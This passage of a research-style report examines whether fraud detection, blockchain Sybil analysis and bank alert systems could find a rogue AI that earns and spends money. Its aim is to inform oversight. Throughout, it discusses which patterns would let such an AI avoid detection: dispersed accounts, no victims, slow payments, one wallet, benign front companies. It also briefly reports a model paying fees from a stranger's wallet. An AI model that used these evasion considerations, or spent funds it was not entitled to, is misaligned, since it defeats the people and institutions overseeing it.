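Individual fraudulent transactions can be much harder to find. In a test on about 118,000 transactions, the model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) caught only 28% of the fraudulent ones. Its threshold kept false alarms rare, with 190 of 114,044 legitimate transactions flagged, and 86% of its alerts were correct. This result is not directly comparable with Stripe's, because a card-testing attack consists of many attempts, and each is another chance to detect it. A rogue AI that paid one server bill a month would provide far fewer chances.

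### Account farms

An account farm opens online accounts in bulk, either to sell them or to abuse free offers for new customers. One of the largest known belonged to a group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* estimates that the group created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Buyers used them for ransomware, data theft and extortion.

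Microsoft had been tracking the activity since 2022. In February 2023 one of its researchers noticed a growing number of Outlook accounts in mass phishing campaigns and wondered whether they were related. Another team had seen more bots trying to get past the CAPTCHAs on Microsoft's sign-up pages. Partners and suppliers then complained of harm from the fake accounts. In March, a large customer suffered outages after many fake users signed up for its free trials, and it blocked all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, including those of honest users.

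Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023) reports that the company obtained a court order on 7 December 2023 to seize the group's American infrastructure and take its websites offline. Microsoft had by then been tracking the activity for at least eleven months. Sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, but the group returned with a new website, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024. Payment identifiers helped investigators identify three people behind the group.

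A second case involved phone numbers, which many websites use to check new users by texting them a code. A SIM farm keeps thousands of SIM cards in racks of devices called SIM boxes and rents out their numbers to people who want to pass this check anonymously. The University of Cambridge tracks the daily price of these checks on more than 500 platforms. The Jerusalem Post reported that a number typically costs less than 30 US cents, so verifying forty accounts might cost less than $12. Banks ask for much more than a phone number, but many sites where an AI might look for work or customers may not.

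On 10 October 2025 Latvian police raided a SIM farm whose customers had created about 50 million online accounts. Officers seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 SIM cards, according to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru*. At least 3,200 people had lost a total of nearly €5 million to scams. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes several of these, including one in which victims received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as their son or daughter, who claimed to have a new number and to need money urgently. The police did not say how long the farm had operated.

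Victims' reports led investigators to the farm. Commsrisk's *1,200 Simboxes Seized in Latvia* explains that police gathered evidence of the crimes, linked them to the SIM cards and then located the cards. Austrian investigators alone connected more than 1,700 frauds to the cards. But only one victim was known for every 15,600 accounts, so complaints could expose the operator without identifying most of the accounts. Eric Priezkalns, who publishes Commsrisk, argues that nothing can detect a fraudulent pattern the first time somebody uses a SIM, and one use is enough to open an account. A Latvian police spokesman admitted, "we thought for a long time about how to fight it", according to The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025).

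Some investigations don't start with a victim. In July 2025 Lithuania's telecoms regulator reported suspected SIM boxes in the capital to the police, who opened the case described in Vilnius County Police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports a British trial in which the mobile operator VodafoneThree and the National Crime Agency located SIM farms by sharing intelligence. SIM farms need a lot of equipment connected to a phone network, which the network's operator can look for. An AI that opened accounts one at a time might not use any comparable equipment.

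### Fake customers of AI companies

Account farms also target AI companies, whose free trials give away computing power. Stripe's 2026 talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud* described a single user who had opened more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company without making a legitimate payment. Stripe suspected that 14% of new accounts at AI companies were part of such schemes. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* gave a slightly later figure of more than one sign-up in six.

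Free trial abuse appears to be growing fast. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, by Lin and Wang, reports that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials over the period from November 2025 to February 2026, although better detection could account for some of the increase. Stripe puts the models' precision at 95%, meaning that 95% of the trials they flag are abusive, but it did not say what share of abusive trials they miss. The precision figure also depends on how Stripe decides which trials were abusive, since a user who never intended to pay can look much like one who tried the product and lost interest.

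In the same talk, Stripe said generative AI had made some older warning signs useless, such as nonsensical email addresses and inconsistent names. Stripe now compares devices, internet addresses and other details across the millions of businesses that use its services. This should help detect an AI that writes convincing applications but reuses the same machine.

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, noticed the abuse through its own costs. Its spending on computing for free trials had approached, and in some cases exceeded, its spending on groups of paying customers. It began to require a card for trials and later ended the trials. If a rogue AI got its computing power from free trials, its bank might see nothing, but the companies supplying that power would have a financial reason to investigate.

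Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a case closer to dispersed accounts, in which services resell access to its Claude AI models to Chinese laboratories that it does not allow to buy access directly. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also found groups of accounts that it attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* reports that these accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. Payment details therefore helped to connect accounts that might have looked unrelated, but Anthropic could also compare those details with what the accounts were doing on its service, which a bank could not do.

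### Why victims matter

Most fraud models learn from past transactions labelled as fraudulent or genuine. In card fraud, victims supply many of these labels by disputing unfamiliar charges, which the bank then refunds in a process called a chargeback. Cardholders take time to notice misuse, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) points out, but usually not very long. In one real system, measured in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

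A dispute shows that a payment was fraudulent, but not that it was a card test, and the card networks do not supply that label. Stripe therefore had to develop its own way of labelling card tests. The large number of attempts presumably made this easier, because even a rough method would have produced many examples.

Card testers are also easier to detect because they work quickly and repeat themselves. A stolen number is worth less once the bank cancels the card, so a tester has reason to hurry, and trying a long list of cards quickly produces bursts that Stripe's caps on requests can stop. Repetition leaves links between payments. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Wants Banks to Hunt Fraud Rings, Not Just Bad Charges* (2026) gives the example of a $47 purchase at a petrol station that looks normal until the bank sees the same phone behind 60 disputed charges that week. The bank would have no reason to suspect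 the phone if nobody had disputed those charges.

Fraud models get worse results when labels arrive late. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Parreira and Prati, 2026) tested this on eleven datasets with seven lengths of delay and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. Some labels never arrive. A firm that rejects a payment, for instance, may never learn whether it was genuine. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* found that 78% of transactions by fraud rings took place before any institution had confirmed that the ring existed, rising to 89% with a seven-day delay in confirmation.

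*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a model's decision and learning whether it was correct. In some fields, six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation. With a rogue AI, the blind period might never end. If an AI sold subtitles to satisfied customers through forty accounts, for example, there would be no victim to report it. Banks still have no confirmed cases of rogue AI activity to train a model on.

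The AI would not need to hurry either. If each of the forty accounts paid one bill a month, there would be forty payments a month to examine, whereas Stripe blocked 20 million attempts a day in 2022. A limit on rapid requests would not affect these payments.

### Where fraud tools would carry over

Dispersed accounts are the best match for these tools. As in an account farm, one party poses as many customers and may reuse devices or payment methods. The people whose identities it uses might also complain, which would supply at least a few labelled examples. The main difference is that forty accounts leave far fewer links than 20,000.

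If an overstepping agent uses a stranger's card, the stranger can dispute the charge and the usual fraud controls apply. If it overspends on its principal's card, the payment comes from a customer, and perhaps a device, with a long record of legitimate payments. Stripe now scores some online payments on how likely they are to have been made by a malicious bot. Bakouch contrasts such bots with a customer's authorised agent, but an authorised agent can also make a payment that the customer didn't authorise.

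An ownerless wallet with lawful income would produce neither disputes nor false identities. Fraud tools might still detect the AI behind the wallet if it abused free trials or failed to pay a computing bill. Stripe sells a tool that predicts this kind of non-payment while the charges are accumulating.

The tools would help least with a front company. Storm-1152 and the Latvian SIM farm also looked like ordinary businesses. Storm-1152 had a public website and customer support, and the Latvian company sold phone numbers openly online. Investigators pursued them because criminals used what they sold to harm other people, whereas a front company that sold decent subtitles at a fair price would give nobody a reason to complain.

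## Finding bots and linked wallets on public blockchains

Analysts can monitor a public blockchain without waiting for a victim's complaint or a bank's report, because the ledger shows every payment from every wallet, including ownerless ones. They have developed methods to identify which addresses belong together and which are run by software. Much of this work concerns airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its users and some people pose as hundreds of users to collect more.

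### Grouping addresses

A new Ethereum wallet normally can't send anything until it holds some ether, the network's own coin, because each transaction requires a fee called gas. If one party opens forty wallets, somebody has to send each wallet its first ether, and the ledger records which address did so.

*ZAPs* (SP, S and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this record to keep Sybils out of reward schemes. Zeru Finance runs the system and employs most of the people who wrote the paper. The system looks up the address that first funded each wallet and groups wallets with the same funder into a family. It ignores funders that have paid very many wallets, because these are usually exchanges or bridges (services that move coins between blockchains), whose customers may have nothing else in common.

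The system then measures how much the wallets in a family differ in the timing and amounts of their transactions and in the services they use. For each attribute, it divides the standard deviation by the mean, then averages the results. A low average means the wallets behave almost identically, which is unlikely if they have independent owners.

In a trial on 500 wallets, the system set aside 39 funders and found 32 families totaling 97 wallets. More than half of the families were pairs, and the largest had eight members. Only nine families passed a further check on the funder. One pair had received about $191 million and sent out the same amount, which looked more like part of an exchange than a set of fake users. SP and colleagues do not compare the families with any independent record of who owned the wallets, so the trial doesn't show how many families actually shared an owner.

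Analysts can also group addresses by where they send money. An exchange usually gives each customer a personal deposit address, so two wallets that pay into the same one probably have the same owner. On Bitcoin, one payment can draw on several addresses, and the sender normally needs the keys to all of them, so those addresses probably share an owner too. But wallets with different owners can show any of these patterns for innocent reasons. An employer may fund wallets for its whole staff, a man may pay into his wife's exchange account, and several Bitcoin users can combine their payments into one transaction. FATF (2026) reports that some services now obscure who paid for a wallet's gas, which makes the first funder less informative.

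### Comparing wallets' histories

Wallets that share an owner often also have similar histories. In *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these similarities to train a classifier on data from the exchange Binance, where three of them work. They recorded when each address first received gas, first made a transaction, first took part in an airdrop activity and was last active. Sybil addresses tend to go through these steps in quick succession shortly before the airdrop, while an ordinary user's wallet goes through them at irregular intervals.

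They then traced the money two steps back and two steps forward from each address, and summarised the amounts and the number of connections in this small network. One common Sybil pattern is a star, in which a central wallet sends money to many others that have little other activity. In all, the classifier used 75 measures per address.

The data covered 193,701 addresses, 23,240 of them labelled as Sybils. The classifier found 92% of the Sybils, and 94% of the addresses it flagged were Sybils. At those rates it would wrongly flag about 1,300 of the other 170,461 addresses, a false positive rate of 0.8%. A method from the analytics company Trusta, which groups addresses without learning from labelled examples, found 82% of the Sybils, and 80% of the addresses it flagged were Sybils.

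Some of the labels behind these figures may be wrong. Binance identified suspects through manual analysis and clustering, took back their rewards and let them appeal. An address counted as a confirmed Sybil if nobody appealed or the appeal failed, so an innocent owner who didn't appeal would have been counted as a Sybil. Because Binance used clustering to help select suspects, the score partly measures how well the classifier reproduces that clustering. Liu and colleagues also removed addresses that had been active for more than a year, because Sybil operators usually abandon theirs quickly. A rogue AI that kept the same wallets for years would therefore be unlike any Sybil in the study.

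### Telling software from people

Linked wallets are not necessarily run by software, since one person can run forty by hand. Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024) tried to distinguish addresses run by software from those run by people in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, which defines a bot as an address that has sent at least one transaction that software prepared and sent without human oversight.

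Two annotators reviewed all 270 addresses that had sent transactions in two Ethereum blocks (batches of transactions) from September 2022. They labelled each address as bot or human based on its history and any information about it online. They disagreed on 31 addresses, which a third annotator decided. The final labels were 137 bots and 133 humans.

The classifiers used 83 measures of each address's activity over about two weeks. The most useful included how evenly an address spread its transactions around the clock, how many it sent and the highest gas price it paid. Another of these, which Niedermayer and colleagues call "sleepiness", is the average length of an address's longest break between transactions in each two-day period. This helps identify bots because people have to sleep, whereas a bot's longest break may last only minutes.

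One of the best classifiers labelled 83% of addresses correctly. It found 77% of the bots, and 87% of the addresses it flagged were bots. These figures imply that it mistook about 16 of the 133 humans for bots, a false positive rate of 12%. The sample is small and overrepresents busy addresses, because a busy address is more likely to appear in any two blocks. The labels are the annotators' opinions, and the data are older than today's AI agents. An agent that trades rarely and takes a while to compute each trade might look more like a person than like the bots of 2022.

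Many of the bots were not suspicious. When Niedermayer and colleagues used an algorithm to group the addresses without the labels, the two most uniform large groups consisted mainly of exchanges' own wallets. The Zeru system had a similar problem with busy users. It classed 44% of wallets as suspicious but did not penalise them, and these wallets earned 84% of all rewards. SP and colleagues believe these wallets include professional traders and institutions whose regular habits resemble automation.

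Another of their tests shows that a detector's accuracy depends on what it treats as normal. They trained a program to look for outliers, using 1,073 wallets that others had linked to hacks and phishing and 383 harmless ones. They scored it by how often it ranked a malicious wallet as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.25 when trained on both kinds of wallet, because the malicious wallets were in the majority and the busy, harmless ones stood out. It scored 0.64 when trained on harmless wallets alone. A monitor trained on a blockchain used mostly by bots could make the same mistake and flag human users as suspicious.

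### The LayerZero airdrop

In 2024, LayerZero, whose software carries messages and assets between blockchains, applied these methods to millions of addresses as it prepared to give away its ZRO token in an airdrop. *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), posted on the company's website, gave Sybil users two weeks to report themselves. Those who did would keep 15% of their tokens, and those LayerZero caught later would get nothing.

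The announcement defined Sybils broadly, including anyone who ran tens, hundreds or thousands of addresses for "industrial farming", but also anyone who had sent one cent back and forth between blockchains or used certain apps. It added, "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil." An address on LayerZero's list might therefore have belonged to someone who did not run many addresses but had used LayerZero in a way the company considered worthless.

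Two outside firms, Nansen and Chaos Labs, helped LayerZero analyse the addresses. Adebajo's *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters* reports that the three first flagged more than 2 million addresses, then cut the list to 803,093 after a review. The published list included the addresses whose owners had come forward.

| Group of addresses | Number |
|---|---|
| Had used LayerZero | Almost 6 million |
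| Owners reported themselves as Sybils | More than 100,000 |
| Flagged in the first analysis | More than 2 million |
| On the list published in May 2024 | 803,093 |
| Sybils by the chief executive's later estimate | About 1 million |
| Eligible for tokens in June 2024 | 1.28 million |

The last two figures come from Qureshi's *LayerZero Announces 1.28 Million Wallets Are Eligible For Airdrop*, which also reported that almost 10 million tokens would go to other users instead of Sybils. According to The Block (2024), traffic on LayerZero fell by 90%, from 348,000 messages a day to 31,000, as many Sybils left, but later recovered to 300,000.

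The firms' exact methods are not public. Nansen has partly described a similar job it did for the blockchain Linea. It looked for addresses with nearly identical holdings and the same sequence of actions, amounts and times, and reduced the number of eligible addresses from 1,297,203 to 780,243. It kept the full method secret and said it would rather miss some Sybils than exclude genuine users.

LayerZero then offered the public a bounty for finding more Sybils, worth 10% of the tokens each Sybil would have received. Each report had to cover at least 20 addresses and explain a method that others could check and that was unlikely to catch real users. One report, Flipside's *Finding LayerZero Sybil Clusters*, identified 263 wallets in four groups based on their sources of funds and similar behaviour.

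Within hours of the bounty's launch, LayerZero had received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024). Some users complained that accusers were knowingly posting false information. The chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, paused the programme and suggested a deposit of about $60 to file a report. In June he was still asking for data on false reports, and Coinlive wrote that users could still object.

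There seems to be no public count of how many appeals succeeded or how many genuine users lost their tokens. The 30,000 appeals equal about 4% of the published list, but this is not an error rate, because real Sybils could appeal too, innocent owners might not have noticed the list, and some appeals were probably against bounty hunters' reports. The first review is a better guide to the uncertainty, because LayerZero and the two firms dropped about 60% of the addresses they had initially flagged.

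Mistakes can also spread from one list to the next. After Hop Protocol's airdrop, some later projects disqualified every address on Hop's list of Sybils. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) calls this inappropriate, and argues that it is hard to be sure accounts are Sybils unless they show both similar sequences of activity and regular transfers between them.

### Wallets of registered AI agents

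To train a classifier to recognise AI agents, researchers would need examples of wallets that agents use, and public registries are an obvious source. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for identifying agents, has had a registry on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, and others followed on BNB Smart Chain and Base. By August, these registries held about 387,000 identities, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026).

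Most of the entries may not be working agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration up to 13 May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one live address where others could reach the agent. Almost half of the Ethereum entries were created in batches of up to 182. The registries also let users rate agents, but Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers as Sybils, depending on the blockchain. A fake review typically cost less than six US cents.

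Even a genuine entry may not identify the right wallet, because an agent's owner can hold the registration in one wallet while the agent pays from another. *The Web4 Agent Economy* looked up the payment wallets behind 746 identities and used the owner's address where the registry gave no separate one, so a person may operate some of the resulting 605 different wallets by hand. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations and lists an agent's own wallet only where one is available. Gong argues that an agent's identity should link its wallet to its operator, the tasks it may perform and its past behaviour, which a placeholder entry cannot do.

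These studies all start from agents that somebody chose to register. Nobody appears to have studied how to identify an unregistered agent's wallet from its transactions alone. A classifier trained on the registries would learn how lawful, publicly announced agents behave, and a rogue AI might behave the same way or quite differently.

### Marino and Juels on hidden agents

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that blockchains could make harmful AI agents harder to notice and stop, because no central authority can block a transaction, nobody can reverse one, and addresses carry no names. They also point to smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that can pay automatically once certain conditions are met, which let an agent hire people who have no reason to trust it.

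The lack of names matters most for detection. If investigators see a fraudulent scheme on the ledger, they may be unable to trace it to a particular agent and shut that agent down. A rogue AI could also raise money through routine trades that look like everyone else's, and people might not notice until it had spent the money on something dangerous. If observers can't tell agents' transactions from people's, they also can't measure how much harm agents are doing or design defenses against it.

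Companies that sell computing power for cryptocurrency may not know that their customer is an AI. Investigators can often attach a name to an address when the owner cashes out through an off-ramp, but Marino and Juels expect this to happen less often as more people pay for things directly with stablecoins.

They nevertheless call for more monitoring, and want researchers to develop tools that help wallets and exchanges look for unauthorised or harmful use of cryptocurrency by agents, such as by watching for agents' "signatures" in market manipulation. They would extend existing fraud-detection systems, such as those of the analytics company Chainalysis, to rogue AI. They also suggest closer monitoring of wallets known to belong to agents, and proof of human approval, such as a biometric check, for unusual payments on platforms that can freeze funds. Their paper is a position paper that does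 not test any of these ideas or describe what an agent's signature would look like.

Their proposal would work better for detecting harmful conduct than quiet saving. Market manipulation and theft leave victims and unusual price movements, which exchanges already look for. Routine trading leaves neither, and Marino and Juels expect a rogue AI that trades this way to go unnoticed. The research on Sybils offers some help if the AI uses many wallets, because trading through forty of them might reveal their common control even if every trade was ordinary, but it would not help with an AI that used only one.

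### Places where nobody has to report

No firm has a duty to report payments between self-hosted wallets. FATF calls this a structural gap, although stablecoin issuers can freeze coins and sometimes file reports. In FATF's July 2026 survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated such payments as high risk, but only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess data on how common the payments are. FATF has tried to estimate the total, but figures from different analytics companies varied too much for it to publish an estimate.

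Decentralised exchanges are a second gap. Each is a set of smart contracts that swaps one token for another and can serve any wallet without requiring an account or a name. They are part of decentralised finance (DeFi), which also includes lending. FATF's standards apply to a DeFi service if a person or company controls it or has enough influence over it, but not if it is truly decentralised.

Governments have hardly begun to apply the FATF standards to DeFi. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered the FATF survey's questions on DeFi, 132 had not identified any service on their territory that the standards cover. Only 26 had assessed the risks. Four had introduced a licensing or registration requirement, two had licensed or registered a service, and one had taken enforcement action.

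DeFi activity is at least concentrated. FATF (2026), a press release on a separate report about DeFi, estimates that the 20 largest services account for more than 70% of activity, and that many supposedly decentralised services still have someone who can change their software or who holds much of the voting power. A regulator could start with those people, but they could probably see no more about a trader than the ledger shows, because their software never asked for a name.

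### From linked wallets to an AI without a principal

Grouping wallets works best when an actor spreads its activity across many of them. If an AI paid the first gas for forty wallets from one address and used them all the same way, an analyst might well find the whole group. But a person collecting free tokens could produce the same pattern. LayerZero estimated that its own users included about a million Sybil addresses, so the AI's forty would be a tiny fraction of the total.

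A bot classifier could also show that software probably sent the transactions. As with bank accounts, this would not distinguish a simple script from an AI agent, or a lawful agent from a rogue one.

The ledger gives the least information about who is behind a transaction. A valid signature shows that a person or program had the key, but not who was entitled to use it. In the OpenAI incident, the model paid its fees from a stranger's test wallet whose recovery phrase was public. An analyst who saw only the ledger would have had no reason to think that anyone but the wallet's usual owner had made the payment.

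The ledger could still help investigators find a person to ask. If the first gas for a suspicious wallet came from a customer's account at an exchange, the exchange would know that customer's name. Investigators could then try the same test as a bank and ask the customer to pause the agent. If the payments continued, the customer probably did not control the agent, though someone else might.

If an AI's first coins came from donors or customers, the same search would lead to people who had only sent it money and might not know who could stop it, or whether anyone could.

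## Calculating how many alerts would be false

Every method of looking for rogue AI in payment records would also flag some innocent customers. If rogue accounts are rare enough, almost all of the alerts from even an accurate method will be false.

### One true alert in 1,100

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all monitored accounts that are rogue. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of rogue accounts that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Together they give the precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are rogue:

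precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that in some future year AI agents operate 100 million accounts, 100 of which are rogue, and that a monitor flags 90% of the rogue accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. These four figures are assumptions. The monitor would raise 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so its precision would be 0.09%, or one true alert in about 1,100.

For one alert in ten to be true, the system could raise only 810 false alerts alongside the 90 true ones. That would require a false positive rate of about 8 in a million.

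Before any alert, the odds that a given account is rogue are 1 to 999,999. To meet the same requirement, the monitor must raise those odds to 1 to 9, which takes evidence about 111,000 times more likely to appear on a rogue account than on an innocent one. The evidence in the example is only 900 times more likely (90% divided by 0.1%). A second source, independent of the first, would have to supply evidence about 120 times more likely to appear on a rogue account than on an innocent one.

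Even a ratio of 900 is optimistic compared with existing detectors. Ahmad and Deodhar's model for finding money mules in India, which was trained on confirmed mules, caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other accounts, a ratio of about 180. The Binance classifier for Sybil addresses had a ratio of about 120.

The number of false alerts also depends on the period the rate covers. If the monitor flagged a different 0.1% of innocent accounts every month instead of every year, it would produce 1.2 million false alerts a year.

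### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 rogue accounts | 900 | 100,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 10 rogue accounts | 9 | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10 million accounts in all | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 110 |
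| 1 billion accounts in all | 90 | 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sensitivity of 45% | 45 | 100,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| False positive rate of 0.5%, as for the Indian mules | 90 | 500,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 110 |

Sensitivity matters least, since catching every case would improve precision only slightly. The base rate and the false positive rate have equally large effects, but a designer has much more control over the false positive rate. Raising the alert threshold usually lowers both the false positive rate and the sensitivity, which can be worthwhile here. If a stricter threshold missed half the cases that the monitor now catches but cut false alarms a hundredfold, one alert in 23 would be true.

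The number of rogue accounts is the least certain assumption. It may be zero now, in which case every alert would be false. The total number of accounts that need monitoring is easier to change, because registering lawful agents could exclude many of their accounts.

### How many agents there are to watch

The figure of 100 million accounts is for a possible future. Agents make many payments today, but the amounts are tiny, and estimates depend heavily on what the analyst counts.

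Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses data from the analytics firm Artemis to estimate that the payment scheme x402 handled about $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions from its launch in May 2025 to April 2026, excluding test payments and trades that people make with themselves. The newer Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), writing for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 settlements worth $52.7 million by September 2026. He then removed payments that didn't look like commerce, such as those from an address to itself or to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half the money. To estimate how much of that came from AI agents, he applied a loose test and a strict one. The loose test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and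 varied in amount. The strict test also required months of such activity and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money by the strict test and 7.5% by the loose one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million.

Neither test would help much with detecting a rogue AI. A rogue AI that paid $2,860 a month for an H100 chip would fail both, because its average payment would be far above a dollar. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may leave out agents that pay a single service repeatedly. There are also no true labels to check either result against.

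*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, counts more broadly, covering every payment on five blockchains that used the same kind of signed authorisation as x402. There were 18.3 million such payments in August 2026, but 88% of the money went through one contract for moving coins between blockchains, which was unrelated to agents. Most of the small payments came from two repeating loops. Without these, about 2.2 million agent payments a month remained, among thousands of buyers and sellers. By "agent" Bitquery means software that pays without a person's approval, whether or not it uses AI.

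A monitor should raise alerts about accounts rather than single payments. In one of the loops, a wallet on the Base blockchain paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, usually less than a cent at a time. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of payments would have raised about 13,200 alerts about that wallet alone.

If only 10,000 accounts belonged to agents and one of them was rogue, the monitor in the example would raise about ten false alarms a year, and one analyst could check them all. But this assumes somebody already knows which accounts agents operate. A bank that cannot tell an agent's account from a person's has to screen everybody. These counts also leave out agents that pay by card.

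Screening for software first would not narrow the search much on a blockchain. *Stablecoin Payments* (Batra, Zevin and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy BCG with the data firm Allium, found about $62 trillion of stablecoin transfers in 2025. They attributed about $50 trillion, or 80%, to bots, likely bots and internal transactions. After they also removed intermediate steps within transactions, $4.2 trillion remained.

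The 80% is a rough estimate of the share of money that software moves. Batra and colleagues treated any wallet with at least 1,000 transactions or $10 million of volume in 30 days as a possible bot, so the total probably includes some busy human traders. The share of wallets that software runs could be much lower. If it were also 80%, learning that software ran a wallet would make it only 1.25 times as likely to be rogue as before, even if software ran every rogue wallet.

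### Comparison with the alerts banks already handle

Banks already work with systems that may not be much more precise than one true alert in 1,100. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, covered 19 large American banks' work against money laundering in the previous year. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of SARs. Multiplying the two rates gives one follow-up for every 625 alerts.

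This comparison is rough because the SAR total includes fraud cases that did not begin with a money-laundering alert, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. A follow-up also doesn't prove that the customer did anything wrong. Still, the result suggests that banks can run a monitoring system in which the great majority of alerts produce nothing useful, although it is less clear that they should.

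European figures from the same period were somewhat better. According to BusinessLive's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017), the police agency Europol found that European banks had flagged almost a million suspicious transactions in 2014 and that police investigated about one in ten. The comparable American figure is the 4% of SARs, not the one in 625 alerts, because bank staff had discarded most of their alerts before they reported the rest to the police.

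SAR filings to FinCEN have grown since then, reaching 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, gives a lower figure of 4.1 million for calendar 2025 because she excludes corrections and reports on continuing activity, which add about 20%. She quotes Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo, as saying that nobody had ever got into trouble for filing too much.

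More recent evidence of the reports' usefulness is patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the government has no comprehensive data on the outcomes of illicit-finance cases. It said that several agencies collect parts of the data, some of which may be incomplete. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that investigators had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Filing one of these reports requires no suspicion, so investigators probably use SARs more often.

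Terrorism is the rare threat that most resembles rogue AI. FinCEN reports that 636 SARs in fiscal 2025, about one in 7,500, included subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme. Some of these SARs may have concerned ordinary fraud or debts, and the count excludes terrorism suspects known only to other agencies.

In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users of the reports, 86% said the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's value. But in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Court (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, that most filings have limited value for law enforcement. He singled out the rule on unexplained transactions as a cause of excessive filing. An American bank might report an AI's lawful income under that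 same rule.

### Staff time

The 100,000 alerts in the example would have added 0.6% to the alerts that the 19 banks reviewed in 2017. The number of reviewers needed would depend on how thoroughly they examined each alert.

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) estimates that a bank needs 20 minutes to decide whether a case merits a SAR. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would take about 33,000 hours, or 19 people working 1,800 hours a year. This estimate is low because the 20 minutes start only after an analyst has judged an alert to be genuine and gathered the information for a case, and FinCEN had no data on how long that takes. FinCEN allowed another 25 minutes to record a decision not to file, a step that is now optional.

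The Bank Policy Institute's survey implies a higher figure of about 88 people for the extra alerts. The 19 banks surveyed employed over 14,000 people on this work, or one for every 1,140 alerts, though their duties also included checking new customers and filing cash reports.

A bank that reported every flagged customer to protect itself would need far more staff. According to SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024), a statement by a securities industry group and four other associations, banks spend 21.41 hours for each SAR they file. FinCEN's estimate at the time was 1.98 hours. The 21.41-hour figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which wants lighter reporting duties. If that figure is right, reporting all 100,000 customers would occupy about 1,200 people for a year.

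Banks could employ 19 or even 88 more people, but getting them to recognise a rogue AI would be harder. An analyst who reviewed 1,140 alerts a year would see about one true case a year, with no earlier case to compare it with. The other alerts would come from businesses such as traders, subtitle companies and bakeries with new purchasing agents, and the true case might look like any of them.

AI could do some of the reviewing. Butler expects banks to use groups of AI agents that screen a case, reach a decision and write it up, so a small team could handle dozens of cases a week instead of a handful. But she and Richards think this will produce more SARs, not necessarily better ones. The work would then move from the banks to the investigators who read the reports.

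### One AI with fifty accounts

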